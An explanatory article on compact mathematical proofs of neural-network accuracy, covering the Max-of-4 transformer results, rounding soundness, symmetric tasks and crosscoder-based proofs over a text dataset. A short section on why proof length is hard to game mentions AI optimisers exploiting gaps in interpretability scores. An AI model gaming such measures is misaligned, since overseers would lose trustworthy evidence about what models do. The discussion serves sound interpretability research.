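# Compact proofs of model accuracy over a fixed finite evaluation dataset

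## What it means to prove a score on a fixed test set

A compact proof of model accuracy is a mathematical proof that a particular neural network scores at least a stated accuracy, and it takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the approach on a small artificial task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They kept their proofs short by reverse-engineering the trained network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow, a practice called mechanistic interpretability.

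Most quoted accuracy figures are computed on a benchmark's test set, which is a fixed, finite list of labelled examples. A theorem about such a set concerns only the average over those examples, and whether the score carries over to new ones is a separate inference. Nobody seems to have a useful compact proof of this kind for a whole network yet. The nearest attempt, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), lays out a proof for a small language model on a dataset of text, but the error terms are still too large for the bound on the full model to be meaningful.

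### The classifier and the list

CIFAR-10 is a typical fixed evaluation set. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made it by labelling part of a collection of 80 million tiny images. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) documents the work. Krizhevsky's download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. In the simplest version, the test file is 30,730,000 bytes long and has 10,000 rows, each with one byte for the label and 3,072 for the pixels (32 × 32 × 3 colours).

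An image classifier is a function that takes those 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a University of Washington lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2025) write the classifier as a function of both the image and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Running the function on one image is called a forward pass.

Lecture slides by Batra contain a forward pass small enough to do by hand, with four pixels and three classes. The pixels are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, plus a constant of 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide has 61.95, which leaves out the constant), so the classifier outputs "dog". Computing the three scores takes 12 multiplications and 12 additions, or 24 floating-point operations (FLOPs).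 The same kind of classifier for CIFAR-10 needs 61,440 FLOPs per image and about 614 million for the whole test set. Deep networks stack many such layers with simple nonlinear functions in between, and need far more FLOPs.

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the output matches the label. An old convolutional network that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline has an 11% error on the test images, so it gets about 8,900 of them right and has an accuracy of 0.89.

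### The theorem and its proof

Gross and colleagues wrote their target theorem in a general form:

s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

M is the network, t an input, l its label, and D a probability distribution over label-input pairs. The function f compares the label with the network's output; for accuracy, it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. E stands for the expected value, so s̄ is the true accuracy under D, and b is the lower bound the proof establishes.

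Nothing in this form requires D to be spread over a large space. Let it put weight 1/N on each of N listed examples, and the expected value becomes an ordinary average:

s̄ = (1/N) × [ f(l₁, M(t₁)) + … + f(l_N, M(t_N)) ] ≥ b.

CIFAR-10's test set has N = 10,000 images, so proving the bound b = 0.85 means proving that the network labels at least 8,500 of those particular images correctly. This claim involves no probability. Accuracy on this set is always a whole multiple of 1/10,000, so a proof that it is at least 0.85003 also proves that it is at least 0.8501.

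Gross and colleagues proved theorems only for a task in which every input is equally likely. They note that the method extends to other distributions if one changes the weight on each group of inputs. But they warn that the bound may then be poor, because too little of the proof's computation may go to the inputs that carry most of the weight. This warning applies directly to a fixed test set of, say, ten thousand photographs, which is very far from a uniform distribution over all possible pixel arrays.

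A proof in this style combines a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number, with an argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Q and a record of running C on a particular network together prove that the output is a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Jason Gross, the lead author, said in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP that C is in practice a function in PyTorch, the neural network library. Q is so far a pen-and-paper argument, though it could be written in a proof assistant.

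In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every listed example and returns the fraction it gets right. Q takes one line, because C's output equals the accuracy by definition and is therefore a valid lower bound. At the other extreme, C returns 0 without using the weights, and Q only has to state that accuracy can't be negative. Because Q covers all weights, it also holds for any other network of the same shape, and only C has to be run again. With a fixed evaluation set, C must also include the list of examples, since the weights don't determine which examples are in it.

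Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the computation needed to run C, both in FLOPs and by how fast it grows as the network and its inputs get bigger. They leave out Q because the network's weights alone take up far more room than any reasonable Q. The proof can use any formal system in which checking time grows in proportion to proof length.

The time it takes to find a proof does not count toward its length. Mathematicians have always distinguished finding a proof from checking it, and for networks the two can take very different amounts of time. Some of the programs use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Gross and colleagues count only the work of checking that the parts have the right form and multiply back to the original matrix. In general, a proof can contain any string as a hint, however hard it was to find, if the checker can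 quickly confirm what the hint is supposed to show. On a fixed evaluation set, the search may well include running the network on the entire list, in which case whoever finds the proof already knows the exact accuracy.

### The line from nothing to brute force

Someone who understands nothing about the network can still prove a lower bound on its accuracy by running it on some of the examples and counting the rest as wrong. Each correct output adds 1/N to the bound. Gross described the result to Filan as a straight line that starts at 0% for no work, passes through 50% for half the examples, and goes flat when it reaches the true accuracy. This works even if the network makes mistakes, because one can select examples that it gets right, and the proof doesn't count the work of finding them. With k well-chosen forward passes, the bound is the smaller of k/N and the true accuracy s̄.

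For the CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 89%, the line runs as follows.

| Forward passes in the proof | Proved bound | Tightness | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | none |
| 100 | 1% | 0.011 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.56 | 2 |
| 8,900 | 89% | 1 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 89% (exact) | 1 | 1 |

Tightness is the proved bound b divided by the true accuracy s̄. The compression ratio is the length of the brute-force proof divided by the length of the proof being measured. The last 1,100 forward passes only establish that the network's accuracy is at most 89%, and don't raise the lower bound.

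The proof from 5,000 forward passes is technically compact, since it uses half the compute of brute force, but it isn't interesting. An interesting proof would give a higher bound than running examples does with the same compute. For example, it might prove a bound of 80% with the compute of 2,000 forward passes, where running examples gives 20%. The additional 60 percentage points have to come from something other than running examples.

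A bound is vacuous when it is true but useless. Gross and colleagues use the word for bounds near 0%, but on CIFAR-10 a natural threshold is 10%. A program that outputs "frog" for every image scores 10%, because 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are frogs. A proved bound of 7% therefore doesn't show that the network does better than a constant answer.

### A rule or a list

The main task in Gross and colleagues was to output the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such sequences, all equally likely. Because simple rules define both the distribution and the correct label, one can prove things about inputs without running the network on them. For instance, exactly 64⁴ − 63⁴ = 1,024,255 of the sequences contain a 63. If a single argument about the weights establishes that the network is right whenever a 63 is present, its accuracy is at least 6.1%. A group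 of inputs that one argument handles in this way is a case. When a rule defines the distribution, one can calculate each case's share of the inputs by counting.

CIFAR-10's test set is not defined by a rule. No formula picks out its 10,000 images from the 256³⁰⁷² possible pixel arrays or gives their labels, which are just bytes in a file. Suppose someone proves that a network outputs "ship" on every array in some large region. To use this to calculate accuracy, they need to know how many test images fall in the region and how many of those are labelled "ship", which they can only find out by going through the file. Checking whether an image falls in a region can take much less compute than a forward pass, and any reduction in compute would have to come from that difference. But the check has to be repeated for every image, whereas if a rule defined the dataset, the images could be counted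 without checking each one.

Brute force is more practical on a fixed list of inputs than on every possible input. Gross told Filan that an exhaustive run over sequences of four numbers takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each further number multiplies the count of sequences by 64, and Gross and colleagues estimated that twenty numbers would require about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, more than any computer will ever perform. At that size, nobody can check a proof unless it is compact. For a fixed list, the brute-force proof has a fixed length that is usually short enough to run, and somebody has usually run it already to report the score.

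### When a run counts as a proof

Treating the record of a run as a proof ignores rounding. Q is an argument about real numbers, but the network runs in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in double precision with downward rounding: 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 evaluates to 1. Deployed systems do not always fix the order. *TAO* (2025) attributes variation in results to reordered sums, merged operations and scheduling, and cites work in which networks with a valid proof in real arithmetic fail when run.

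*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reaches the strict conclusion that nobody can verify a floating-point network without knowing the order of all its operations. On that view, a brute-force record proves only the score of one run on one machine, because an image whose top two scores are nearly tied might get a different label in another run.

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition under which the order of additions doesn't affect a network's output in float32, the common 32-bit format. Every float32 number is a whole number times a power of two, so a layer's inputs, weights and constants can be scaled by suitable powers of two to become whole numbers. For each unit in the layer, the condition bounds the sum of the absolute values of the constant and of each input times its weight, all in scaled form. If this sum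 is at most 2²⁴ for every input in the domain, float32 stores every partial sum exactly, so no rounding occurs in any order. When this holds in every layer, the float32 network equals the exact one on that domain, and running it on every input in a finite domain, such as a test set, is a proof.

The condition requires every operation to use standard 32-bit or wider arithmetic, round to the nearest value, and avoid overflow and the loss of very small values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list common settings that violate it, including the reduced-precision TF32 units on graphics processors, automatic switching to 16-bit numbers, and fast convolution methods (Winograd and FFT).

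Their networks satisfy it easily because a language model wrote the weights directly, mostly as small whole numbers or short binary fractions. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values up to 255, a first-layer unit with whole-number weights would stay within the limit if its 3,072 weights averaged about 21 in absolute value. Trained networks will rarely satisfy the condition because a typical trained weight uses all 24 bits of float32's precision. On the grid, such a weight is a whole number above 8 million, so multiplying it by a pixel value of 3 exceeds the limit.

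For such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a running bound on the rounding error. The bound is zero at the input and grows at each layer with the sizes of the weights and activations. If the exact output is further from the decision threshold than the final bound, the float32 decision is the same whatever order the arithmetic is done in. For their network that reads Roman numerals, the total error is at most 0.0088 and the margin is 0.5.

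The same idea should work for a test set. An image counts as correct only if the right class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than the sum of the two scores' error bounds, so near-ties count as wrong. Computing the error bounds takes about one extra matrix product per layer, which roughly doubles the length of the proof. It is not known how many CIFAR-10 images would meet this condition in a deep trained network, since a worst-case bound may grow over many layers until it exceeds the actual margins between scores.

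Gross and colleagues described the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic but left measuring it to future work. If rounding changes the output of C by less than ε and the network's accuracy by less than ε′, the proved bound falls from b to b − ε − ε′. On a fixed evaluation set, ε′ need only cover the share of images whose correctness rounding can change, which is probably a tolerable loss for an accuracy bound. Rounding errors are most dangerous when an attacker can search for an input that exploits them, and nobody can choose new inputs for a fixed set after the proof is finished.

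## The case for proof length as a measure of understanding

To give a better bound than running examples does at the same proof length, a proof has to cover many inputs with one argument, and finding such an argument normally requires knowing how the network works. Gross and colleagues therefore use proofs to measure understanding, with a shorter proof and a tighter bound indicating that the proof's author understands more about the network. The brute-force proof treats every input as its own case, which takes no understanding. Someone who knows that a network handles a thousand inputs in the same way can replace a thousand forward passes with one check. If they are wrong, the bound falls, because a valid proof has to allow for anything the network might do on those inputs.

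Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks. The proofs turned out to be very hard to get, and grading explanations became the main purpose. Gross also called the search for reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. A short, tight proof that somebody found without that understanding would refute this claim.

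### Why the measure is hard to game

Such a measure could serve as a target for AI systems that interpret other AI systems. A powerful optimiser will exploit any gap between a score and what it is supposed to track. Gross's example of a weak target is an OpenAI project in which one language model wrote labels for the neurons of another. It is hard to say how far to trust those labels or how much they help.

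Causal scrubbing, an earlier test of explanations, randomises everything in the network that is irrelevant according to the explanation and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. An explanation that consists of the whole network passes perfectly. Penalising explanations with many components does not prevent this, because an optimiser can propose a single component that runs the whole network. Scoring explanations by the length of their description has a different flaw, because a short, accurate description can leave out how the weights produce the behaviour. "It outputs the maximum" is such a description of a network that computes a maximum perfectly.

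Proof length deals with all of these. Offering the whole network as the explanation leads back to brute force, so the proof is no shorter. "It outputs the maximum" proves nothing until someone connects it to the weights, and the computation for doing so counts toward the length. For this to work, the checking program must return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The program therefore can't raise the bound just because an explanation claims 100% accuracy.

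An optimiser could still exploit the theorem. Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a formula, and a proof of a poor substitute might be worthless. Gross answers that we can always fall back on the theorem that the model does as well as it does on the dataset we care about. With a fixed evaluation set, this is the accuracy theorem with b at or near the true score. Brute force already proves it, but Gross wants a short proof, because a short proof has to pick out the parts of the network that produce the score. He hopes that the same parts matter for the property people really care about. He would accept similarly weak theorems about safety, such as that a second model classifies the outputs as safe.

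Gross used a web browser to show how much a modest theorem can rule out. A proof that the browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also proves that no attacker can run arbitrary code on it, since such code could print documents. An accuracy theorem about a fixed dataset rules out less than this analogy suggests, because it covers only the inputs in that dataset, while the browser theorem covers every possible input.

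Filan objected that a bound on training data would not help with outputs that only look good, or with rare inputs on which a model does something catastrophic. Gross replied that one can prove the theorem over a far wider distribution, such as all sequences up to some length, and that a readable proof of why outputs look good would help people tell whether they actually are good. The first reply no longer uses the fixed dataset. The second needs a proof so informative that Filan became more pessimistic about ever getting one, and Gross agreed that his pessimism was warranted.

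### How the Max-of-4 networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on their four-number task, called Max-of-4. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

Each network is about the simplest possible transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. It turns each of the four numbers into a vector of 32 values and adds another vector for the number's position. Then it computes an attention score from the last position to every position, including itself. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1 and grow exponentially with the score. The network averages the four vectors using these weights and converts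 the result into 64 output scores, one per possible answer. The last number also adds a little to the output scores through a direct path that skips the attention head.

Softmax is the only nonlinear step, so one can multiply out the matrices on either side of it into tables. One 64-by-64 table holds the attention score for every combination of last number and attended number. Gross and colleagues split this table into simple parts with a singular value decomposition and found that the largest part is about 620 times the size of the next. The table is therefore close to rank one, which means that its rows are nearly multiples of a single row. The rows are also nearly equal, so the last number hardly affects the attention scores. Along each row the score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so the network gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it.

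A second table lists how much each attended number adds to each of the 64 output scores. Numbers above about 6 add the most to their own score. The network therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Copying is unreliable only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

Sequences are hard for this mechanism when other numbers are close to the maximum. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 gets a weight of 3.4 and each 49 gets a weight of 1. The 50 therefore receives about 53% of the attention and the 49s together receive the other 47%, so the model favors the right answer by only a narrow margin.

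### Merging sequences into cases

Gross told Filan that, for the first large saving, it is enough to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number and to treat everything else as error.

For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the network is right if the output score for 40 is higher than the score for every wrong answer. Ignoring positions for now, we can take the difference between the score for 40 and the score for one wrong answer, and multiply it by the softmax denominator. The denominator is positive, so this doesn't change which score is higher, and each number in the sequence now adds its own separate term. The total is therefore exactly halfway between the totals for the sequences (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). If 40 has the higher score in both of those, it also has the higher score in the original sequence.

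The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Position has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Each check also takes much less computation than a forward pass, because it reads from tables that the proof computes once.

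Sub-cubic proofs have to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, so they use a gap, such as 5, and group together all numbers at least that far below the largest. They assume that the network attends to whichever number in the group would hurt its accuracy most. If a sequence contains a smaller number that is closer to the largest than the gap allows, the proof counts that sequence as wrong. The search for the best gaps is slow, but it doesn't count toward the proof's length.

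This group treatment discards information about which numbers occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases, 0 and −10, gives −10, as if y had two values at once. Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking worst cases. Without this averaging, the sub-cubic bound falls by half.

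All of these proofs have to replace the unexplained parts of the network with the worst values those parts could take. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, often test an explanation by replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros, averages, or values from other inputs.

### Results for 151 networks

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives average bounds for some of these strategies over the 151 networks. They measure lack of understanding by "unexplained dimensions", roughly the number of free values that a proof has to compute because its author has no explanation for them.

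| Proof | FLOPs | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, no averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention checked in time proportional to its weights | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

On these figures, the cubic proof has a compression ratio of 2²², or about four million, and proves 95% of the true accuracy. But the brute-force figure looks too high, because it implies 8 million FLOPs per sequence, and a network with 8,320 weights and four positions needs only about 2¹⁶, or 65,000. Brute force would then take about 2⁴⁰ FLOPs, and the compression ratio would be about 33,000. The cubic proof is still far above the straight line, because the same compute would be enough to run only about 500 of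 the 16.8 million sequences, which would prove an accuracy of 0.003%.

The proofs in the last two rows require computation that grows more slowly as networks get larger, but at this size they require no less computation than the plain sub-cubic proof and give worse bounds.

In the table, shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which is consistent with a link between length and understanding. Some of this correlation is built in, since both numbers go up with the amount that a proof enumerates. Comparing networks under the same strategy gives better evidence. Where the attention table is closer to rank one, so that the explanation fits the network better, proofs of equal length give tighter bounds. For one group of strategies, closeness to rank one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound. Across all strategies the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding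 have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. In their explanation, people writing proofs use the extra understanding to shorten them, which worsens the bound.

They also applied the strategies to networks for longer sequences. The cubic proof gives average bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, each in under two minutes. For twenty numbers it takes about 2²⁹ FLOPs, compared with 2¹⁴⁸ for brute force. This is the best demonstration so far that understanding can replace computation. But the ratio is so large because each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs and adds little to the proof, whereas a fixed evaluation set doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

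### Structureless noise

The bounds fall steeply for proofs shorter than the cubic proof, largely because of small leftover terms. The attention table is a product of four matrices. Multiplying them out makes it easy to see that the product is nearly rank one, with a tiny remainder, but the shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication. They instead approximate each matrix by its main part and bound the combined effect of the leftovers.

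The leftovers look random. Each entry in the product of four leftovers is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the terms' signs are random, most of the sum cancels, and it is typically about as large as 181 terms (the square root of 32,768). A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for all 32,768 terms having the same sign. Gross's slides in Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) give an example. They bound the largest difference between two entries in a row of the leftover product, which limits how far the leftovers can shift attention from one number to another. Computed exactly, this difference is about 1.8. A method that multiplies out some of the matrices gives a bound of 5.7, and the method that takes the least computation, which multiplies out none, gives 97.

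With errors of that size, the accuracy bound becomes trivial. Gross and colleagues recovered part of the loss with further tricks, reaching the 31.6% in the last row of the table. A similar shortcut for the direct path, without those tricks, gives a bound of about 0.0000034, or 57 sequences out of 16.8 million.

This is a problem for the measure as well as for the proofs. Removing the noise from the attention table does not hurt the network's accuracy, so a researcher who ignores the noise has understood the network in the ordinary sense, but their proof fails. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up over a network's layers. Gross compared this to random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular. Verifying this for a given collection requires comparing every pair, unless someone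 chose the vectors by a systematic rule.

Compact proofs should be harder to find for deeper networks. Multiplying out four matrices is feasible even in a large model, but with nonlinear steps in between, a proof has to cover all the ways those steps might interact, and the compute required approaches that of running the model on every input. The Topos Institute slides list exponential growth of error with the number of layers as an open problem. Possible remedies include retraining the network to suppress the noise, or estimating the effect of the noisy parts instead of proving it.

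### Smaller input sets with more symmetry

Two later studies use input sets about as large as a typical test set. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so there are 59² = 3,481 input pairs. These networks contain a layer of 512 ReLUs, nonlinear units that replace negative values with 0. Earlier researchers had described what this layer does only by running it on every pair.

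Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a frequency k, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit contributes one rectangle under the curve, in the way that students approximate an area by adding up strips. The error of such an approximation depends on the widths of the rectangles and on how steep the curve can be. It doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one calculation covers all 3,481 pairs. The computation grows with the number of units plus the number of inputs, where brute force grows with their product.

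For the main network, the proved limits on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, and anything below 1 is informative. The actual errors are between 0.03 and 0.05, so for most frequencies the proved limit is more than ten times the actual error. The proofs cover only the output of this one layer, and Yip and colleagues don't derive an accuracy for the whole network from them. They think the limits are loose because nobody knows why the rectangles' overshoots and undershoots cancel so well. Gross told Filan that whenever he could not shorten a proof, he found on closer inspection that he had not understood that part of the network.

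The study by Wu and colleagues gives accuracies. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 input pairs. The checking program uses an explanation of the weights to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the idealised network is symmetric, its score for the correct answer exceeds the next highest score by the same margin on every pair, so a single forward pass is enough to find that margin. The program then bounds how far the real network's output scores can be from the idealised ones on each pair, and counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

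This takes 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound averages 50.4% over 100 trained networks, but it is at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half. Running examples for 0.75 seconds would prove a bound of roughly 34%, so the method does far better than running examples for the same time on some networks and worse on others.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that in many of them the weights departed from the explanation. In the 55 networks without these departures, the average bound is 91.7%. They also turned an earlier explanation of the same kind of network into a proof, and the proof gave a bound of 0% every time. Its proponents had supported that explanation with experiments that intervene on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true and got results in the same direction.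 This is the best evidence that proofs can catch errors that other tests miss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that although a tight bound strongly supports an explanation, a poor bound may only mean that someone clumsily translated a good explanation into a proof.

These input sets are close in size to CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000 images. One is about a third as large, and the other is 44% larger. The proofs are short because both sets contain every possible input and a rule connects the inputs, not because of the sets' size. Applying a symmetry of the task to an input pair gives another pair in the set, and the rule also gives the new pair's correct answer. If a network respects the symmetry, one check covers all the pairs that the symmetry connects. CIFAR-10 has no such rule, and even if a classifier treats a photograph and its mirror image identically, the mirror image is generally not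 in the test set, so there is no second forward pass to save.

Gross uses "symmetry" more loosely, to mean any difference between inputs that a network ignores. In text, capitalisation might be one such difference. He argues that a network that generalises at all must treat new inputs like ones it has seen, so there should be some inputs to merge. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that one can recognise the similar inputs with little computation, or that a list of 10,000 contains enough of them.

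### Changing the weights on the cases

One can move a proof to another distribution by reweighting its cases, because one part of the program that Gross and colleagues wrote bounds the accuracy within each case and a separate, much simpler part combines the results. If case i has a proved accuracy of bᵢ and a share wᵢ of the inputs, the overall bound is

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_m b_m.

The same proof strategy also works if we give extra weight to cases where failure is more serious, or if we bound the number of failures.

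The accuracy bound can be much worse under a different distribution, though. The 2,401 sequences made up of numbers from 0 to 6 are 0.014% of all sequences, so a proof can count them all as errors and barely lower its bound when every sequence is equally likely. Under a distribution that puts half its weight on them, doing so lowers the bound by 50 percentage points. This is why Gross and colleagues warn about distributions that are far from uniform.

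For a fixed evaluation set, wᵢ is the share of listed examples that fall into case i. For a list of 10,000 random Max-of-4 sequences, running the network on all of them takes about 670 million FLOPs. The cubic proof takes 34 million, plus a few comparisons per sequence to find its case, so it would be about 20 times shorter and would probably prove an accuracy near 95%. For a list of 500 sequences, the proof would be no shorter than running the network, because the general argument takes the same amount of computation however many examples it covers.

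Photographs are harder in both respects. A proof that covers all pixel arrays is almost entirely about images that aren't in the dataset. And no one has found cases for photographs that take as little computation to recognise as "the largest number is 40". Gross doesn't expect useful compact proofs for today's large language models unless developers retrain them to make proofs easier. Otherwise, he expects a proof to amount to running the model and skipping a few inputs that are almost identical to others.

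## How a proof over a text dataset is built from learned features

A file of stories, like CIFAR-10's test set, isn't defined by a rule, but the stories have parts in common. Many of them put a comma after "One day", and a network may well process that comma the same way every time. If it does, one calculation about the comma can replace many forward passes. Gross described to Filan a way to build a proof on this idea. A training procedure finds the recurring parts, and each part serves as a case. An example usually belongs to several cases at once.

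*Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out this construction and tries part of it on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. Earlier compact proofs each required a person to write a new argument by hand, whereas this construction uses the same argument for every network and changes only the learned parts.

### Storing the dataset as features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Interpretability researchers look for recurring parts of these vectors by training a sparse dictionary, a fixed list of directions called features. Adding up a few features approximates any vector the network produces. Most of these dictionaries cover a single layer, but Anthropic (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which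 covers many layers with one shared list.

A crosscoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a token's activations at all the chosen layers and produces a vector u with one entry per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns u back into activations, using a separate matrix W_l for each layer l:

activations at layer l ≈ W_l u.

Each column of W_l is the direction of one feature at layer l, so a short list of feature strengths gives an estimate of the token's activations at every layer. A dictionary for a single layer wouldn't be enough for a proof, because it doesn't predict how the next layer processes a feature.

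Preparing the proof means running the network and the encoder over the whole dataset and recording u for every token. This takes more computation than brute force, but it is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't count toward the proof's length. A badly chosen u makes the bound looser but never invalid.

These lists take about 108 bytes per token, because each of the 20 active features needs 11 bits to identify it among the 1,536 features and another 32 to give its strength. The token itself fits in two bytes. The proof therefore contains a copy of the dataset about 50 times the size of the original, and it covers only the stories in that copy.

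### The score that the features imply

The checker first computes the score the network would get if the crosscoder were perfect. For each token, it skips the intermediate layers and decodes u at the last layer. It then multiplies the result by the network's output matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and compares these logits with the token that comes next in the text.

It then has to allow for the crosscoder's errors. The simplified proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* leaves out the input and output matrices and treats the loss as the distance between the last layer's activations, a_N, and a target vector y. By the triangle inequality,

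‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − W_N u‖ + ‖W_N u − y‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The checker can compute the second term on the right directly. The rest of the proof bounds the first, which is the distance at the last layer between the network's real activations and the crosscoder's guess.

If this distance is at most ε, we can compute an accuracy with a margin test like the one for rounding errors. A prediction counts as correct if the right next token's score, computed from the features, exceeds every other token's score by more than ε times the distance between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix.

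### Carrying the error through the layers

At the input, the checker looks up the token's true starting vector and measures its distance ε₀ from the guess W₀u. The network then applies a sequence of steps f₁, f₂ and so on, up to f_N. Suppose the guess is within ε_(l−1) of the true activations before step l. After the step it is within

ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + δ_l, where δ_l = ‖f_l(W_(l−1)u) − W_l u‖.

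K_l is a Lipschitz constant for the step, which means that two inputs a distance r apart give outputs at most K_l · r apart. The first term is therefore the old error, stretched by the step. The second term, δ_l, is new error. It compares the crosscoder's guess for this layer with the result of running the step on its guess for the layer before. After three steps, the total is

ε₃ = K₃K₂K₁ε₀ + K₃K₂δ₁ + K₃δ₂ + δ₃.

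Every later step multiplies an early error. A four-layer transformer has eight steps, one for attention and one for the neurons in each layer. If each step doubled the error, the starting error would grow 256-fold.

Experiments with larger transformers suggest that the growth could be far worse. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained transformer weights during training to limit a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. They computed this bound by combining the bounds of the components, much as the crosscoder proof does. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. That model's largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, but a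 proof can't use this fact without establishing it.

The bounds of Newhouse and colleagues hold for all possible inputs. For a fixed dataset, K_l only has to hold between each token's true activations and the crosscoder's guess, which should allow much smaller constants. Attention needs some restriction on its inputs anyway. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It has one within any bounded region, but according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound grows with sequence length and input size.

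Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It divides each vector by the spread of its entries, so it greatly stretches differences between vectors whose entries are nearly equal. A small constant added to the variance limits the stretch. The TinyStories-33M configuration file on Hugging Face sets this constant to 10⁻⁵, which gives a limit of about 316, ignoring the learned scale. The model has two normalisations in each of its four layers, and eight in a row could multiply an error by 10²⁰. The amplification on real tokens is probably far smaller, but to rule out the worst case, the proof needs a lower bound on the spread of the activations at every layer, obtained without running the layers.

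### Features that meet at a neuron

Computing δ_l exactly by running step l on the crosscoder's guess for every token takes as much work as brute force. The checker saves work only if it does the calculation once per feature instead of once per token. This works if the step's output for a sum of features is close to the sum of its outputs for each feature.

Let g_v(u_v) be an estimate of what feature v adds to the next layer when its strength is u_v, whatever other features are present. Then

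δ_l ≤ ‖f_l(W_(l−1)u) − Σ g_v(u_v)‖ + Σ ‖g_v(u_v) − u_v w_v‖,

where both sums run over the features and w_v is column v of W_l. Each term in the last sum depends on a single number, so the checker can tabulate it in advance and then needs only about 20 lookups per token. The first term is the interaction error, which measures how much the features affect one another inside the step.

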